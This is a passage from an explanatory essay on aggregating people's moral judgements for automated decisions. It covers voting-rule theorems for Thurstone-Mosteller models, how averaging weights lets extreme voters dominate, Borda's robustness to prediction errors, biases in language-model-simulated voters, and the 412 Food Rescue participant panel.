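- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, so exchanging two options on every ballot exchanges them in the result.
- Monotonicity: if a winning option moves up on some ballots, it still wins, and no losing option becomes a winner.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland all satisfy these axioms. According to the theorem, if the profile comes from a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the highest average score is among the winners under any rule that satisfies them. The same holds for the Plackett-Luce model, which uses a different noise distribution and gives the logistic choice probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options. The option may not be the only winner, because rules can produce ties and even a useless rule that declares every option a winner satisfies all three axioms.

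The system can therefore skip the election. It multiplies each option's features by the average weights, adds them up and takes the highest total.

The proof relies on a relation called swap dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that has *a* above *b* has at least as much support as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. For example, if 7% of voters rank the options *c, a, b, d*, then at most 7% may rank them *c, b, a, d*, and the same must be true of every other such pair of rankings. This condition is very demanding, and in most profiles there are many pairs of options in which neither swap-dominates the other.

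In a Thurstone-Mosteller profile, though, every pair does. Let *a* and *b* have average scores μₐ and μ_b, with μₐ at least as high as μ_b, and take any two numbers *u* > *v*. The noise follows a bell curve, so the ratio between the probability density of *a* scoring *u* while *b* scores *v* and that of the reverse is

exp[2(*u* − *v*)(μₐ − μ_b)].

Neither bracket is negative, so the ratio is at least 1. Whatever the other options score, *a* is therefore at least as likely as *b* to get the higher of the two numbers. Adding up over all the scores that produce a given ranking with *a* above *b* shows that this ranking has at least as much support as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped.

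Now suppose that some rule satisfying the axioms elects *b* but not *a*. Wherever a ranking with *a* above *b* has more support than its counterpart, exchange *a* and *b* on the surplus ballots. This only moves *b* up and *a* down, so by monotonicity *b* still wins and *a* still loses. But the ballots now form the original profile with *a* and *b* exchanged throughout, so by neutrality *a* should win and *b* should lose, which is a contradiction. Therefore, whenever *b* wins, *a* wins too. If *a* has the highest average score, it swap-dominates every other option. Since some option has to win, *a* must be among the winners.

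This result does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because it does not assume Unrestricted Domain, the requirement that a procedure handle any rankings the voters might have. A Thurstone-Mosteller model can produce only profiles in which the same option has the most first places, has the most Borda points and wins its head-to-head contests. It cannot produce Condorcet's cycle or the nine-voter election from the first section, where pantry A had the most first places but lost to B head to head.

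A divided electorate can produce both, even if each voter follows a Thurstone-Mosteller model, because a mixture of such models is generally not a Thurstone-Mosteller model. So the theorem does not settle which rule is right when people disagree in these ways, because the averaging step has already replaced their individual preferences with a profile on which the rules agree. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a small number of summary models, each representing part of the electorate, might be more accurate than one. They also point out that their theorem would then no longer apply, so the designers would have to choose a voting rule.

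### Consistent choices when options disappear

The first section also described a Borda election in which the winner changed when two losing options became unavailable, although no voter had changed their mind. A rule is stable if this never happens. More exactly, if options are removed and at least one of the original winners remains, the new winners must be exactly the original winners that remain.

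Noothigattu and colleagues prove that Borda and Copeland are stable when the profile comes from a Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model. With such a profile, both rules elect exactly the options with the highest average score. An option's average score depends only on its own features and on β̄, so removing other options cannot change it. A car that would choose to hit the wall from five options will still choose the wall if two of the others are blocked.

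The proof requires a voting rule that always rejects an option when another has a real advantage over it, and plurality does not always do so. In one of the paper's examples, 35% of voters rank three options *a, b, c*, another 35% rank them *b, a, c*, and the rankings *c, a, b*, *a, c, b* and *b, c, a* get 10% each. Under plurality, *a* and *b* tie with 45% of first places each, even though *a* swap-dominates *b*. If *c* is removed, *a* wins by 55% to 45%.

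*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends these results to more rules and more kinds of noise. It replaces swap dominance with two weaker relations. Under majority dominance, *a* is better than *b* if at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. Under position dominance, *a* is better than *b* if at least as many voters put *a* in first place as put *b* there, at least as many put it in the top two, and so on down the ballot.

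In general, majority dominance and position dominance can favour different options. Fioravanti and colleagues use a profile equivalent to eleven voters: four rank the options *a, b, c*, two *b, a, c*, three *b, c, a* and two *c, a, b*. Majority dominance favours *a*, which beats each of the other options by six votes to five. Position dominance favours *b*, which has five first places to *a*'s four and is in the top two for nine voters, compared with eight for *a*.

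If the profile comes from a single random utility model, position dominance and majority dominance agree, and so do the rules based on them. Position dominance gives the winner under Borda and any other rule that awards strictly fewer points for each lower place. Majority dominance gives the winner under eight rules based on head-to-head contests, such as minimax, which elects the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. Fioravanti and colleagues prove the result for a family of noise distributions that includes the normal, Poisson, gamma and binomial.

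"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" argues that agreement among voting rules on the summary model's profile helps a designer justify the system's decisions, because the designer can appeal to the good properties of all these rules at once. That seems too generous to me, since the rules may still disagree on the voters' profile. A designer who wants to claim that a decision would win under both Borda and minimax should check this on the individual voters' models, at least for a sample of cases.

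### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting and the averaging separately. To test the fitting, they simulated voters with known weights. They generated answers from those weights, fitted models to the answers, and held one Borda election with the true weights and another with the fitted ones. They reported the percentage of cases in which the two elections had the same winner.

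| Invented voters | Features | Options per case | 30 comparisons each | 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Picking one of five options at random would match the true winner 20% of the time, so even the lowest figure is far better than chance. The conditions are favourable, however, because the invented voters follow the Thurstone-Mosteller model exactly, with fixed weights and no thresholds or changes of mind. The test therefore measures how much accuracy the system loses by having few answers, but not how well it works if real people don't fit the model.

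The real data have fewer comparisons per voter than any of these invented sets, with only about 14 to fit 23 weights. With 20 invented voters, doubling the number of features to 20 reduced the accuracy at 30 comparisons by almost ten points. But increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy by five points, and the Moral Machine had over a million voters. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel out when the system combines them, though errors that many voters share will remain.

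To test the averaging, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda election on the mean profile. With invented voters whose true weights they knew, agreement reached 93.9% as the number of voters grew. They could not compute the mean profile for the Moral Machine's 1.3 million voters, so they estimated it by repeatedly drawing a random voter and then a ranking from that voter's fitted model. Over 3,000 test cases, the summary model picked the same winner as this sampled election in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten.

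These last two figures compare the shortcut with the full election, so they don't measure how often the car does what the voters want. Both methods use the same fitted weights, and if those weights misrepresent voters, the two can agree perfectly while both are wrong. The 98.2% is good evidence that the shortcut is faithful to the fitted models, but it is not evidence that the models represent people accurately. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they could not test the real system against people's true votes, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million voters would have voted on the test cases.

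The figures also don't show which cases make up the remaining 1.8% and 4.9%. Many may be close calls, where the sampled election could have picked the wrong winner by chance. A shortcut that fails only when opinion is almost evenly split does little harm, but averaging weights can fail when most people lean one way and a few are extremely consistent in the other direction, which is more worrying.

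### How one voter can overrule two

In a simple example, three voters decide whether a car should sacrifice one passenger or one pedestrian, and this is the only feature that differs between the options. Two voters have a weight of 1 for this feature, which means they lean towards sacrificing the passenger. The third has a weight of −5 and strongly favours sacrificing the pedestrian. The average weight is (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1, so the car sacrifices the pedestrian, although two of the three voters lean the other way.

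An election on the mean profile has the opposite result. Each of the first two voters would sacrifice the passenger with probability Φ(1), about 0.84, and the third with probability Φ(−5), practically zero. These probabilities average about 0.56, so the vote is 56% to 44% for sacrificing the passenger. Under the summary model, with its weight of −1, only 16% of voters would sacrifice the passenger.

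An extreme voter has less influence in an election than when voters' weights are averaged. A voter's probability of choosing an option must stay between 0 and 1, so a weight of −50 has no more effect on an election than a weight of −5, though it counts ten times as much in an average.

The weights don't show whether the third voter cares five times as much as the others, in which case a utilitarian might accept this result. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everybody, so it can represent someone who answers more consistently only by giving them larger weights. If a voter answers many questions in which the options differ by one unit of a single feature, and picks the same side 84% of the time, the fitted weight is about 1. A weight of 5 describes someone who would depart from their usual answer about once in 3.5 million such questions. This person may care deeply about pedestrians,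 or may just be applying a simple rule without much thought.

Someone who cares a great deal about both sides and agonises over the choice will waver, so they get small weights and have little influence on the average. If Moral Machine visitors resemble the participants in the kidney surveys, who were less consistent when they considered more features, the average gives extra influence to people who considered the fewest features.

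The problem can become more severe with only 14 answers. If the 14 differences between the paired outcomes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, some set of 23 weights fits all 14 answers, whatever the voter chose. Doubling those weights improves the fit because it moves every Φ closer to 1, and each further doubling improves it again. Maximum likelihood then has no solution, and the weights grow until the software stops. A common remedy is to add a penalty for large weights. The paper doesn't mention one, so for many voters the size of the weights may reflect the software's settings more than the person's preferences.

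The relative sizes of the weights within one voter's vector are still informative. If a voter almost always saves humans over dogs but wavers between men and women, it is fair to conclude that species matters more to that voter than gender. The problem arises when the system compares the length of one voter's vector with another's. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a parallel project on kidney exchange. They write that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient's value to society is nine times as high. The same caution applies to adding up weights that come from choice probabilities.

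One possible fix is to scale every voter's vector to the same length before averaging. The three voters above would then have weights of 1, 1 and −1, with an average of ⅓, so the majority would win. This gives each person the same total influence, which is closer to the idea of a vote. Visitors who clicked at random would also get full influence, though if there are many of them, their random directions should largely cancel out. A system that has more time to decide than a car does can avoid the issue by counting a separate ballot from each voter's model, as the food rescue system does.

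### Borrowing information from other voters

An algorithm can infer little about a person from fourteen answers alone, but it can infer more if it also knows what people are usually like. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) use this idea in a hierarchical model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They assume that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, follow a bell curve around the group's average. The algorithm estimates the average, the spread and each member's weights together, so one person's answers help it predict everyone else's.

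The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, a voter's answer about an infant is evidence about both weights. Kim and colleagues also reduce the number of weights from 24 to 18 by describing characters by more general features, so that a female doctor counts as female and as a doctor.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on Moral Machine visitors who had completed a full session of 13 dilemmas. For groups of 4 to 128 people, they fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Unlike the 98.2% above, this test compares predictions with real people's choices. They also fitted three simpler models. Two gave everyone the same weights, one using the original characters and the other the general features. The third gave each person separate weights but shared no information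 between people.

The hierarchical model's predictions kept improving as the group grew. The model that fits each person's weights separately did not improve, because it cannot use other people's answers. The 2018 system also fits each voter in essentially this separate way. Noothigattu and colleagues cite these results as a way to address their shortage of answers per voter.

Sharing information also keeps the weights from growing without limit, since a weight far outside the group's usual range becomes very unlikely unless the person's answers strongly support it. However, this may make a voter with few answers look more like the group than they are. Someone with an unusual moral view would have to answer more questions than a typical voter before the model represented that view properly. A later section considers how much this matters for minorities.

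Kim and colleagues found some evidence that the fitted scores correspond to something in people's minds. They compared the model's predictions with response times for 22,451 judgements from 1,727 visitors in the United States, and found that people took longer when the predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. This suggests that the gap between two scores reflects how easy the decision is, which is different from how much the person cares about it. A visitor could quickly choose to save the fitter pedestrian and still consider the matter unimportant.

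### One or two questions per voter

If the car uses only the average weights, fitting a model to every voter may be unnecessary. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per voter is enough to find the average voter, provided there are enough voters. They again assume that each voter scores options with a weighted sum, but they give every voter's weight vector θ a length of 1. This rules out the case of the three voters, since nobody can gain influence by having a longer vector.

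The method asks each voter about a randomly chosen direction *q*, which is a way in which two options can differ, such as "more children among the victims, fewer dogs". A voter who prefers the first option contributes the vector *q*, and one who prefers the second contributes nothing. The directions a voter would approve form a half-sphere centred on θ, the voter's weight vector. When the algorithm averages over that half-sphere, the parts perpendicular to θ cancel, leaving a vector that points along θ. Its length is a known constant *c* that depends only on the number of features. So the average contribution from many voters, divided by *c*, is the average of their weight vectors.

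The number of voters required grows in proportion to *d*/ε², where *d* is the number of features and ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error takes four times as many voters, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many. By this standard, 14 answers per person is more than necessary. The Moral Machine's shortage of answers matters only because the 2018 method fits a separate model to each voter before averaging the models.

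The method also works when answers are noisy, as long as everyone's noise follows the same pattern. Ge and colleagues show that noise shrinks the constant *c*. If some voters are noisier than others, they will therefore count for less here too. The effect is limited because even a perfectly consistent voter can contribute only one *q* per question. In the example with weights of 1, 1 and −5, pooling the answers directly gives the 56% to 44% result, and the third voter no longer overrules the other two.

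If each voter makes only one comparison, some kinds of disagreement can't be detected. Suppose half the voters have the weight vector θ and the other half have its opposite, −θ. Every question then splits the voters 50 to 50, whatever θ is, so a population divided over whether to spare the young looks the same as one divided over whether to spare pedestrians. Two comparisons per voter distinguish these populations, because in the first, a voter's answers to two questions about age will tend to match.

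In principle, two comparisons are enough to recover the entire distribution of voters' weights. The designers could then look for options that do well on average without dividing people. Ge and colleagues consider a score equal to the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half the voters give one option 0.9 and the other half give it −0.1, while everyone gives a second option 0.3. The first has the higher average, 0.4, but its standard deviation is 0.5. If the designers subtract half of the standard deviation, the first option falls to 0.15 and the second wins with 0.3.

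With two comparisons per voter, the number of voters needed to estimate the average and the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Finer details require far more voters. For a statistic that involves products of four weights, Ge and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the 14th power of the number of features plus one, which for 23 features is more than 10¹⁹ voters. A better method might need fewer, but two answers per voter are unlikely to be enough to map an electorate's moral views in full detail.

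Asking how strong a preference is can replace the second question. If each voter reports only whether they strongly prefer one option, meaning they score it higher than the other by more than some threshold, one answer per voter identifies the whole distribution for almost any threshold. Ge and colleagues don't yet know how many voters this would take, and they note that getting people to report the strength of their preferences properly is difficult in practice. People may also mean different things by "strongly", which brings back the problem of comparing the strength of preferences between people.

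All of these results assume that the designers can produce a pair of options that differ in any direction they like, which the Moral Machine could not do. For instance, its passengers have no legal status, and some of its dilemmas isolate a single contrast, such as old against young, instead of picking a direction at random. Ge and colleagues leave open what a designer can learn from a restricted set of questions. The Moral Machine does have an advantage over a survey with a single anonymous question, because it links each visitor's answers. Its data therefore contain information about how people disagree, which the 2018 system loses when it averages the weights.

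## Which voting rules tolerate wrongly predicted votes

The choice of voting rule matters again when a system counts a separate ballot from each voter's model, as the food rescue system does. These ballots contain prediction errors. Kahng and colleagues report that the food rescue models predicted about 90% of pairwise comparisons correctly after each voter had answered roughly 100 comparisons. A ranking of 100 recipients contains 4,950 pairs, so if the models were equally accurate on all of them, each predicted ballot would have almost 500 pairs in the wrong order.

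Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted ballots as on the true ones. In their setup, a rule ranks all the options, and a mistake is a pair of options ranked in the wrong order. They prove that Borda is robust to prediction errors, but that Copeland and many related rules are not. Both proofs assume that the errors in each voter's model are independent of those in other voters' models.

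### A model of wrong ballots

The proofs use the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. If a voter's true ranking is σ*, the probability that the system predicts the ranking σ is

P(σ | σ*) = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z.

Here *d*(σ, σ*) is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise level φ lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is almost always right when φ is near 0, and every ranking is equally likely when φ is 1. The table shows the probabilities for a voter whose true ranking is A, B, C when φ is ½.

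| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38% |
| A, C, B | 1 | ½ | 19% |
| B, A, C | 1 | ½ | 19% |
| B, C, A | 2 | ¼ | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | ¼ | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | ⅛ | 5% |

The rows add up to a 67% chance that the prediction puts A above B and a 76% chance that it puts A above C. Errors are more common between options that the voter ranks next to each other.

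The Mallows model usually describes many people trying to perceive one correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead give each voter their own true ranking, so all the noise comes from the learning algorithm. They consider the model a good fit because the algorithm learns from pairwise comparisons and makes its errors in them.

The value of φ implied by 90% accuracy depends on how far apart the options in the test questions were in the voter's ranking. If they were neighbours, φ is 0.11. If they were the voter's first and tenth choices, φ is about 0.71, and the model orders only 58% of neighbouring pairs correctly. Kahng and colleagues therefore add a parameter κ and treat the measured accuracy β as the accuracy in ordering a voter's first and κ-th choices. They don't claim that test questions all compare these two choices, and they try to prove results that hold for any κ.

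### Why Borda is robust

For any accuracy β above ½ and any small number ε, there is a constant *T* with the following property. If option *x* leads option *y* by at least 2*T*κ log κ points per ballot in the true Borda count, then *x* also leads *y* in the predicted count with probability at least 1 − εⁿ, where *n* is the number of voters. *T* depends only on β and ε, so the guarantee holds for any set of true ballots, and the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as voters are added.

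The proof relies on large displacements being rare. The chance that a predicted ballot puts an option *s* or more places below its true position is at most φ^s/(1 − φ). For the average score of *x* to fall by *s* points, the *n* ballots must lower it by *ns* places in total. Since the errors on different ballots are independent, their probabilities multiply, and any particular way of dividing those places among the voters has a probability of at most φ^(ns)/(1 − φ)ⁿ. The number of ways to divide them also grows with *n*, but when *s* is large enough the probability shrinks faster. So *x* is very unlikely to lose *s* points, and by the same argument *y* is very unlikely to gain *s* points. If neither happens, *x* stays ahead of *y* when its true lead is 2*s*. The last step replaces φ, which nobody can observe, with a bound that uses β and κ.

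Borda is robust because it adds up many small margins. When a model wrongly swaps two neighbouring options in a predicted vote, one gains a point and the other loses one, so overcoming a large lead takes many such swaps in the same direction.

The theorem doesn't give a value for *T*, so Kahng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options to see how large a lead is needed. They drew true ballots around one ranking, or around two opposite rankings split 70 to 30 or 50 to 50. They added prediction noise at nine levels, from φ = 0.1 to 0.9, and recorded how often Borda reversed each pair. With a single underlying ranking, there were no reversals at φ = 0.3 or below. At φ = 0.4 the error rate stayed under 1%, while at 0.9 it exceeded 40% for options with nearly equal scores. At every noise level, the error rate fell quickly as the true difference in scores grew.

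### How a majority can flip

The negative result covers rules that are pairwise-majority consistent. If the head-to-head majority contests produce no ties or cycles, such a rule must rank the options in the order the contests give. The Copeland, Kemeny, Slater, Schulze and ranked pairs rules all belong to this family. Kahng and colleagues prove that for any noise level φ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number of options above two, these rules almost certainly fail in some electorates. Every true majority in such an electorate is a fixed share of the voters, however large the electorate. But the predicted ballots very probably give a different ranking, also without cycles, so every rule in the family returns the wrong ranking.

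The proof uses the two kinds of ballot from the five-voter election in the first section. Suppose 550 voters rank three options in the order A, B, C, another 450 rank them B, C, A, and φ is ½. The last column gives the average result on predicted ballots.

| | True ballots | Predicted ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with A above B | 550 | 474 |
| Voters with A above C | 550 | 569 |
| Voters with B above C | 1,000 | 667 |
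| Borda points for A | 1,100 | 1,043 |
| Borda points for B | 1,450 | 1,193 |
| Borda points for C | 450 | 764 |

Copeland elects A on the true ballots, where A wins both its contests, but on the predicted ballots A usually loses to B, and Copeland elects B. The errors don't cancel because the models reverse A and B more often on the majority's ballots, where the two are neighbours, than on the minority's, where they are at opposite ends. The models reverse them on about 183 of the majority's 550 ballots and 107 of the minority's 450. With more voters, B becomes almost certain to beat A on the predicted ballots. To complete the proof, Kahng and colleagues show that the noise is very unlikely to change the order of the other options or create a cycle.

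The imbalance gets worse with more options. Suppose there are 40 options, φ is 0.71, and the minority ranks A last. The models then almost never reverse A and B on the minority's ballots, but they do so on about 42% of the majority's. With enough voters, even an 80% majority for A over B would become a majority for B over A in the predicted ballots.

Such electorates may be unusual, and the theorem doesn't show how often they occur. In ordinary elections, Borda does seem more robust than its rivals, but by less than the worst case suggests. In the three-candidate estimates in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022), random errors changed the result 6.6% of the time under Borda and 9.6% under ranked pairs at the lowest noise level, and 21.4% and 24.3% at the highest. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) reports a similar advantage for Borda over plurality, whose winners usually changed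 after fewer random swaps.

### When the models make the same mistake

Suppose that all 100 voters truly rank the options A, B, C and φ is again ½. If the errors are independent, about 67 of the predicted ballots put A above B, and both Borda and Copeland will almost certainly rank A above B too. If every model makes the same error, the 100 predicted ballots are identical, and a third of the time they all put B above A. Any rule that keeps an order shared by all ballots then gets the pair wrong, and having 10,000 voters instead of 100 would not make this less likely.

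A large Borda lead still gives some protection, because even shared errors must move options several places in the rankings to overturn it. But adding voters no longer brings an exponential improvement, because the proof of that improvement relies on multiplying the probabilities of independent errors.

Shared errors are likely whenever the models lack the same relevant information. The food rescue models all use the same features to describe a recipient. If volunteers care whether a pantry has a working refrigerator but the features omit this, every volunteer's model will misjudge the same pantries. An average accuracy of 90% is consistent with either scattered or shared errors.

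As with voters' own mistakes, even independent prediction errors can change the winner if they are more common in some groups. Suppose 60 recipients rank three options A, B, C and 40 donors rank them C, B, A. The models correctly rank the first choice above the last for 76% of recipients and 98% of donors, which corresponds to noise levels of φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1. On the true ballots, A beats C by 120 Borda points to 80. On the predicted ballots, C beats A by about 110 to 90, because the errors make the recipients look more divided than they are. The Copeland and plurality winners also switch from A to C. Kahng and colleagues assume the same noise level for everyone, so a designer who relies on their result should measure accuracy separately for each group.

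### Voters simulated by language models

Recent studies often predict votes with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, instead of a model fitted to each voter's answers. Language models often make the same errors for many voters and predict some voters' choices less accurately than others'.

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate respondents to surveys about the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They gave the models each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. Claude's prediction of the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points, and Llama's by 1.4.

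The errors for particular groups were much larger. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in all three elections and overestimated it among women, so the predicted gender gap was about three times the real one. Both models also overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans in 2020 by more than 13 points, though this estimate rests on only 89 people.

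Asking the models again did not help. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, so a majority vote over the runs repeated its mistakes. Qi and colleagues also told the models not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, but this raised Claude's error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 points to 25.8. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42% without significantly lowering its accuracy, but leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by about 40% for both models.

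These elections had two candidates, and with two options Borda, Copeland and plurality are the same rule. A better voting rule therefore couldn't have corrected any of these errors. The food rescue models learned from about 100 of each voter's own answers, so they had less need to guess from the groups the voter belonged to. A system with only a few answers per person would have to rely more on such guesses.

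*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared simulated and human votes in US elections and in a participatory budgeting exercise in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents voted on which local projects the city should fund. Simulated ballots agreed with their human counterparts on 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons between options in the US elections, but on only 28% in a survey about hypothetical projects in Aarau and under 6% in the real budget vote.

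In Aarau, simulated and human votes agreed much more on collective results than on individual ballots, especially under two proportional rules. One of these, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Under the two rules, human and simulated results agreed 69.9% on average, about 32 percentage points more than under a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Part of this difference arose because equal shares funds more projects, but an advantage of about 23 points remained when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners. Random individual errors seem to cancel to some extent, and the voting rule affects how much. However, these rules choose a set of projects, so the result doesn't show which rule is best for choosing one recipient.

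Predictions are also less accurate when they can't draw on party loyalty. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well six language models predicted people's preferences between policies from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. When both policies came from the same candidate, the models predicted 65 to 77% of choices correctly. Moral dilemmas may be closer to this case than to a presidential election, since people can rarely follow a party when deciding, for example, which pantry should get the bread.

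*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that a language model's voting advice for Germany also erred in one direction. Its recommendations agreed with those of a model based on experts' ratings of the parties for just under 70% of voters. The language model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the expert-based model did, and almost never recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The expert-based model does not record how people wanted to vote, but these differences would add up if many people followed the same advice.

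### Errors about people and errors about morality

A vote might correct errors in people's own judgments as well as errors in predicting their votes. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, assume there is one correct policy and each person holds an imperfect copy of it. They use learning theory to ask how many people and answers a system needs to find the correct policy with high probability.

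One general method pools all the answers and searches for the single policy that contradicts the fewest of them. Another learns each person's policy separately and takes a majority vote on every case, much as virtual democracy does. Pooling can succeed with only one answer per person if there are enough people.

Zhang and Conitzer then study a setting with *n* features, each of which counts either for or against an option. Each person has a copy of the *n* correct judgements with independent random errors. The number of answers that guarantees success grows roughly with *n*² for pooling, *n*^3.5 for learning and voting, and *n* for an algorithm designed for this setting. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the answers needed for the guarantee by about 4, 11 and 2 respectively. The methods may need fewer answers in practice, but learning a model of every voter looks like an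 inefficient way to find a shared truth.

Asking each person more questions can't fully make up for having too few people. Zhang and Conitzer prove that even with exact knowledge of everyone's policy, a system would need a minimum number of people, because each policy might contain errors. Those errors also have to be independent and centred on the truth.

This approach treats disagreement as error. If 550 people prefer A and 450 prefer B, some of them must be wrong, and the system tries to identify which. For Kahng and colleagues, all 1,000 may be reporting their values correctly, and the only errors are in the computer's predictions. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether a moral truth exists and suggest that one could treat it as a useful fiction. However, a designer who adopts this fiction has no reason to preserve a lasting disagreement.

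Which rule counts as robust also depends on this choice. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah study voters who all try to identify one correct ranking. They want a rule that finds it from a large number of ballots under any reasonable kind of noise. Within a large family of voting rules, only the rule that returns the most common ranking on the ballots does so. This rule differs from both Borda and Copeland.

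### Is robustness a moral reason?

Virtual democracy is meant to decide as the voters would. If a small prediction error sends the food to a different shelter, the people who lose it can fairly complain that the voters would not have made that decision. A designer therefore has a moral reason to prefer a rule that reproduces the true result despite such errors.

However, a robust rule can still be a terrible way to decide. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) points out that a rule that always elects the first candidate is perfectly stable, since it ignores the votes. Obeying a single dictator is also quite stable, because errors on everyone else's ballots have no effect. The survey excludes such rules by requiring each voter to have only a small influence. Among the balanced rules that remain, simple majority is the most stable when there are two options and errors are random and independent.

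*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes robustness as a standard for judging voting rules, but in a different sense from tolerating wrongly predicted votes. It calls a rule robust if, for every possible distribution of voters' preferences, at least one voter gets the outcome they prefer more than half the time. When no distribution is ruled out, the robust rules are weighted majority rules without ties. A designer who cites robustness therefore has to say which kind they mean and why it matters for the decision.

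Stability can also hide how divided the voters are. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) describes an electorate in which about half the voters rank the candidates in one order and the rest in the reverse order. Swapping the top two candidates on a few ballots can change the Copeland winner. The paper counts the lower robustness of the Copeland, Borda and Bucklin rules as an advantage in this case. When voters are almost evenly split, a result that changes easily at least reflects how close the vote was.

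Robustness is also no reason to choose Borda for anyone who thinks that A should win the election with 550 and 450 voters, since A would lose under Borda even if every prediction were correct. They would do better to improve the predictions or correct for the noise before counting. With three options and a known φ, the shares of the six predicted rankings are known mixtures of the six true shares, so a designer with enough voters could estimate the true shares from the predicted ones. With two dozen voters, the estimates would be too uncertain, and it would be safer to ask the voters themselves about close cases.

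Robustness is more useful for choosing among rules that are already morally acceptable, and even then several rules may be robust. Kahng and colleagues expect their positive result to extend to every rule that awards strictly fewer points for each lower place. One such rule could give a voter's first, second and third choices 10, 9 and 0 points, and another could give them 10, 1 and 0. The first rule strongly favours compromise options and the second favours options that many people rank first, so the designer still has to decide how much a second choice should count.

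## Trials with food donations and kidney exchange

Lee and colleagues spent a year building the food rescue system with some of the people it would affect, then ran it on five months of past donations. Other researchers surveyed the public about how to break ties in kidney exchange, where software decides which patients get a transplant. Both groups had to turn people's moral judgements into a form a real allocation system could use, but only Lee's group held a vote.

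### The food rescue panel

412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts to ask for participants, and the researchers chose from the replies to get a mix of organisations. The panel had 23 places: three for the nonprofit's own staff, six for donors, eight for recipient organisations and six for volunteer drivers. A couple shared one of the driver places. The recipients ranged from a pantry with 500 clients a month to an animal shelter. Participants earned $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, and the other eight left early because their jobs or schedules changed.

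The panel included every group that handles the food, but not the people who eat it, who have the most at stake. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

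### Two ways to write down a preference

Participants compared recipients on eight factors:

- the travel time from the donor
- the number of clients
- the clients' access to fresh food
- the median income of their neighbourhood
- its poverty rate
- the number of weeks since the last donation
- the number of donations in the past three months
- whether the donation was a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

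The factors came from earlier interviews by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, published in 2017 as *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The researchers kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have led participants to guess the clients' race, gender or age.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 random pairwise comparisons while thinking aloud, and an algorithm fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to the answers. In a second session, participants wrote their own model by giving each factor a number of points. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model.

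The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers correctly on average, and the hand-written ones 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, and the hand-written one did better for three, who were all volunteer drivers. For one driver, the learned model predicted only 56% of answers correctly, little better than chance, while the hand-written one predicted 80%.

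An average of 83% is lower than the 90% that Kahng and colleagues report for the same project. At 83%, each predicted ballot would have about 70% more pairs in the wrong order than at 90%.

Lee and colleagues also tried more flexible models. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a weighted sum cannot represent. A model with squared terms captured this preference better but predicted slightly worse overall, probably because it had more weights to learn from the same few answers.

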